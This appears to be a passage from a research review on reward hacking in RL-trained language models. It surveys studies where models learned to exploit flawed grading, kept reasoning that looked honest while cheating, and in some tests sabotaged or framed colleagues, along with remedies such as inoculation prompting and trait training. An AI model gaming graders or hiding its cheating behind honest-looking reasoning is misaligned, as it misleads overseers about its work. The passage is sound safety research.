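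In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained the same two base systems on a varied set of flawed programming tasks and reached a more limited conclusion. Their models also learned to cheat and sometimes did so on unfamiliar tasks, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" first. But the models often stopped after trying one idea, even when a little more searching would have found a way to earn the reward. Yudelson and Ivanov think that training taught the models a collection of tricks and a mild preference for using them, not a general drive for reward.

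These findings are compatible because using the quotation marks a grader prefers takes no effort once the model knows the preference, whereas finding a flaw in an unfamiliar task takes effort and skill. A model could therefore have a large grader gap but put little work into finding new ways to earn reward. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) similarly suggests that current models try in a fairly general way to appear successful, but that much of their behaviour comes from separate habits that worked in training.

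Cheating may also lead to misbehaviour that earns no reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that after models learned to cheat on the company's own training tasks, they also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Yudelson and Ivanov list sabotage and cooperation with malicious people among the results. The models had already learned about possible cheats from invented documents or from their prompts, but reinforcement learning made them cheat regularly. The persona selection model predicts this wider misbehaviour if cheating is typical of dishonest characters.

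In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open models. They trained two Olmo models and two gpt-oss models on difficult programming problems with deliberate flaws. When the prompt described the flaws and asked the models not to exploit them, all four still learned to do so in most runs.

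The results on broader misbehaviour were inconsistent. After learning about the flaws from documents, one version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model behaved badly in 65% of tests in which it could frame a colleague. On three other kinds of test, it behaved badly 2.5% to 5.5% of the time. The documents had also made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, so some of the misbehaviour may have come from the documents rather than from rewards for cheating.

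Golechha and colleagues also found that models trained with a KL penalty learned to cheat while their written reasoning often still described an honest attempt at the problem. These models misbehaved less elsewhere than models trained without the penalty. This complicates the idea, discussed earlier, that staying close to the starting model preserves its aims, because a model's reasoning can still read like an honest programmer's after its actions have changed.

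Learning to cheat evidently does not always bring out a villainous character in a model. Yudelson and Ivanov's two models, which had not learned about the cheats beforehand, showed almost no misbehaviour outside tasks with a score to gain. They were capable of it, since both became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on written examples of bad behaviour. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* similarly describes a model that took misaligned actions during reinforcement learning but never adopted a villainous character in its reasoning.

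### Telling the model that a shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting is one of the remedies that worked for MacDiarmid and colleagues. During training, the developer tells the model that the shortcut is acceptable, or even asks for it. The model may still take the shortcut and earn the reward, but it is following instructions instead of breaking them. When the model later receives ordinary instructions, it should be less likely to cheat or behave badly in other ways.

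One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that taking a permitted shortcut is not evidence of a dishonest character. Mallen and Shlegeris explain the same effect through selection. If the instructions allow whatever earns the reward, a model disposed to follow instructions can earn as much as one disposed only to pursue reward, so training is less likely to replace the first disposition with the second.

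Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite intervention, telling their models during training that cheating was completely unacceptable and a sign of a misaligned model. The models cheated less for a while and then resumed, but they did not misbehave more widely, even though the warning should have made that more likely. The models never mentioned the warning in their transcripts, so they may have learned to ignore it without drawing any conclusion about their own character.

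Inoculation prompting doesn't fix the flaw in the reward, and Højmark and colleagues note that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. Developers who can detect cheating can penalise it instead. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with two such penalties, using a small Qwen model on programming tasks and medical conversations. The best interventions performed about as well as training on tasks without the flaw.

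### Lasting shortcuts and rewards for good conduct

A model can learn the same shortcut from rewards or by imitating another model that uses it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, compares the two and describes four tasks with hidden flaws, including one that rewards a model for overstating its confidence in its answers. Models found and used such flaws without being told to, sometimes while their ordinary test scores stayed the same or improved.

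Supervised fine-tuning could transfer these shortcuts from one model to another. In several cases, the shortcut was harder to remove from a model that had learned it through rewards than from one that had copied it. This suggests that the two kinds of training can produce the same behaviour but different underlying dispositions. It does not show that the rewarded model had acquired a new aim, because repeated practice could also make an old habit harder to remove. The shortcuts spread to other tasks only in limited ways, which fits a collection of habits better than a general desire for reward.

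In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen desirable dispositions such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They created realistic conversations that tested these dispositions, added a small number of them to a standard training mixture, and compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of training without them. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered subjects such as deception, reward hacking and harmful advice.

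Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded the model for how it treated the person in the conversation, so honesty affected its score, unlike in training where developers only check answers. Their result shows that reinforcement learning can spread good dispositions, but it does not show that rewarding correct answers would do so.

Even when the added conversations were all about health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking unrelated to health. The model was also harder to push into giving bad advice, but it still responded normally to prompts that asked for a helpful role. When the researchers fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the model with the trait training was damaged less. However, the comparison model for this result had received no reinforcement learning at all, so the benefit may not have come from the traits.

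A reward-seeking model could produce many of the same improvements. If it learned that graders reward honesty, it would give honest answers whenever it thought they might be graded, which includes most benchmarks. The contrastive test could help tell the difference. Researchers would teach one copy of the model that the grader rewards honesty and another that it rewards deception. A model that valued honesty should stay honest in both cases, whereas the late o3 checkpoint probably would not.

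### A new aim or an imitated exam-taker

The o3 results have two plausible explanations. Training may have given the model a desire for reward that the base model lacked. Alternatively, the base model may have learned to imitate people who work to a marking scheme, and training may have made the model play that character more often. Pretraining text contains many such people, including students who study only what will be on the exam and managers who care more about their sales targets than their customers. *Demand characteristics* (2026) compares reward-seeking to a participant in a psychology experiment acting cruelly because the researchers seem to want it.

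Under either account, training changed the balance among the model's goals. It either gave the model a goal that it had not learned by imitation, or brought out an exam-taker whose goal came from human text and took priority over others from the same text. Between the early and late checkpoints, the effect of the grader's preference on broken promises grew from 16 points to 78, and that increase is the same size whichever account is right. The hopeful argument from the start of this report depends on the useful, honest characters staying dominant, so the fact that exam-takers are human too does not support it.

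The published measurements do not settle which account is right, because both predict that the grader gap will grow during training. All four o3 checkpoints came from a run that was already under way, and researchers measured gpt-oss-120b's 33-point gap after OpenAI had post-trained it. The most useful missing measurement is therefore the gap in a base model. Researchers could teach a base model the same opposed beliefs, give it many different openings to continue, and sample it thousands of times. If some of its characters regularly sided with the grader against everyone else, the base model would already contain the kind of character that training could bring out.

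Another test is whether o3 shows the traits that usually go with working for marks in people. A student who works only for marks normally relaxes after the exam, and most such students have limits on what they will do for a better mark. If o3 was imitating such a student, its behaviour should show similar limits and other habits of exam-takers. An aim built by training need not have these limits, and it might lead the model to follow a grader whose preferences no human examiner would have, in settings nothing like an exam.

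Researchers could also find the direction in the base model's internal state that corresponds to working for marks, then suppress it in the late checkpoint. If the grader gap disappeared, the model would probably be relying on something it learned in pretraining. A remaining gap would be weaker evidence for a new aim, because the researchers might not have suppressed all of the old one.

The clearest experiment would change the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about AI. One model would be pretrained on ordinary text and another on text with exams, marking and AI training removed, and both would then receive the same rewards. If only the first model became reward-seeking, imitation would be the better explanation. If both did, the rewards would have been enough to cause it. If both did but the first did so sooner, the ordinary text would have supplied a starting point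 for an aim that long training could produce without it.
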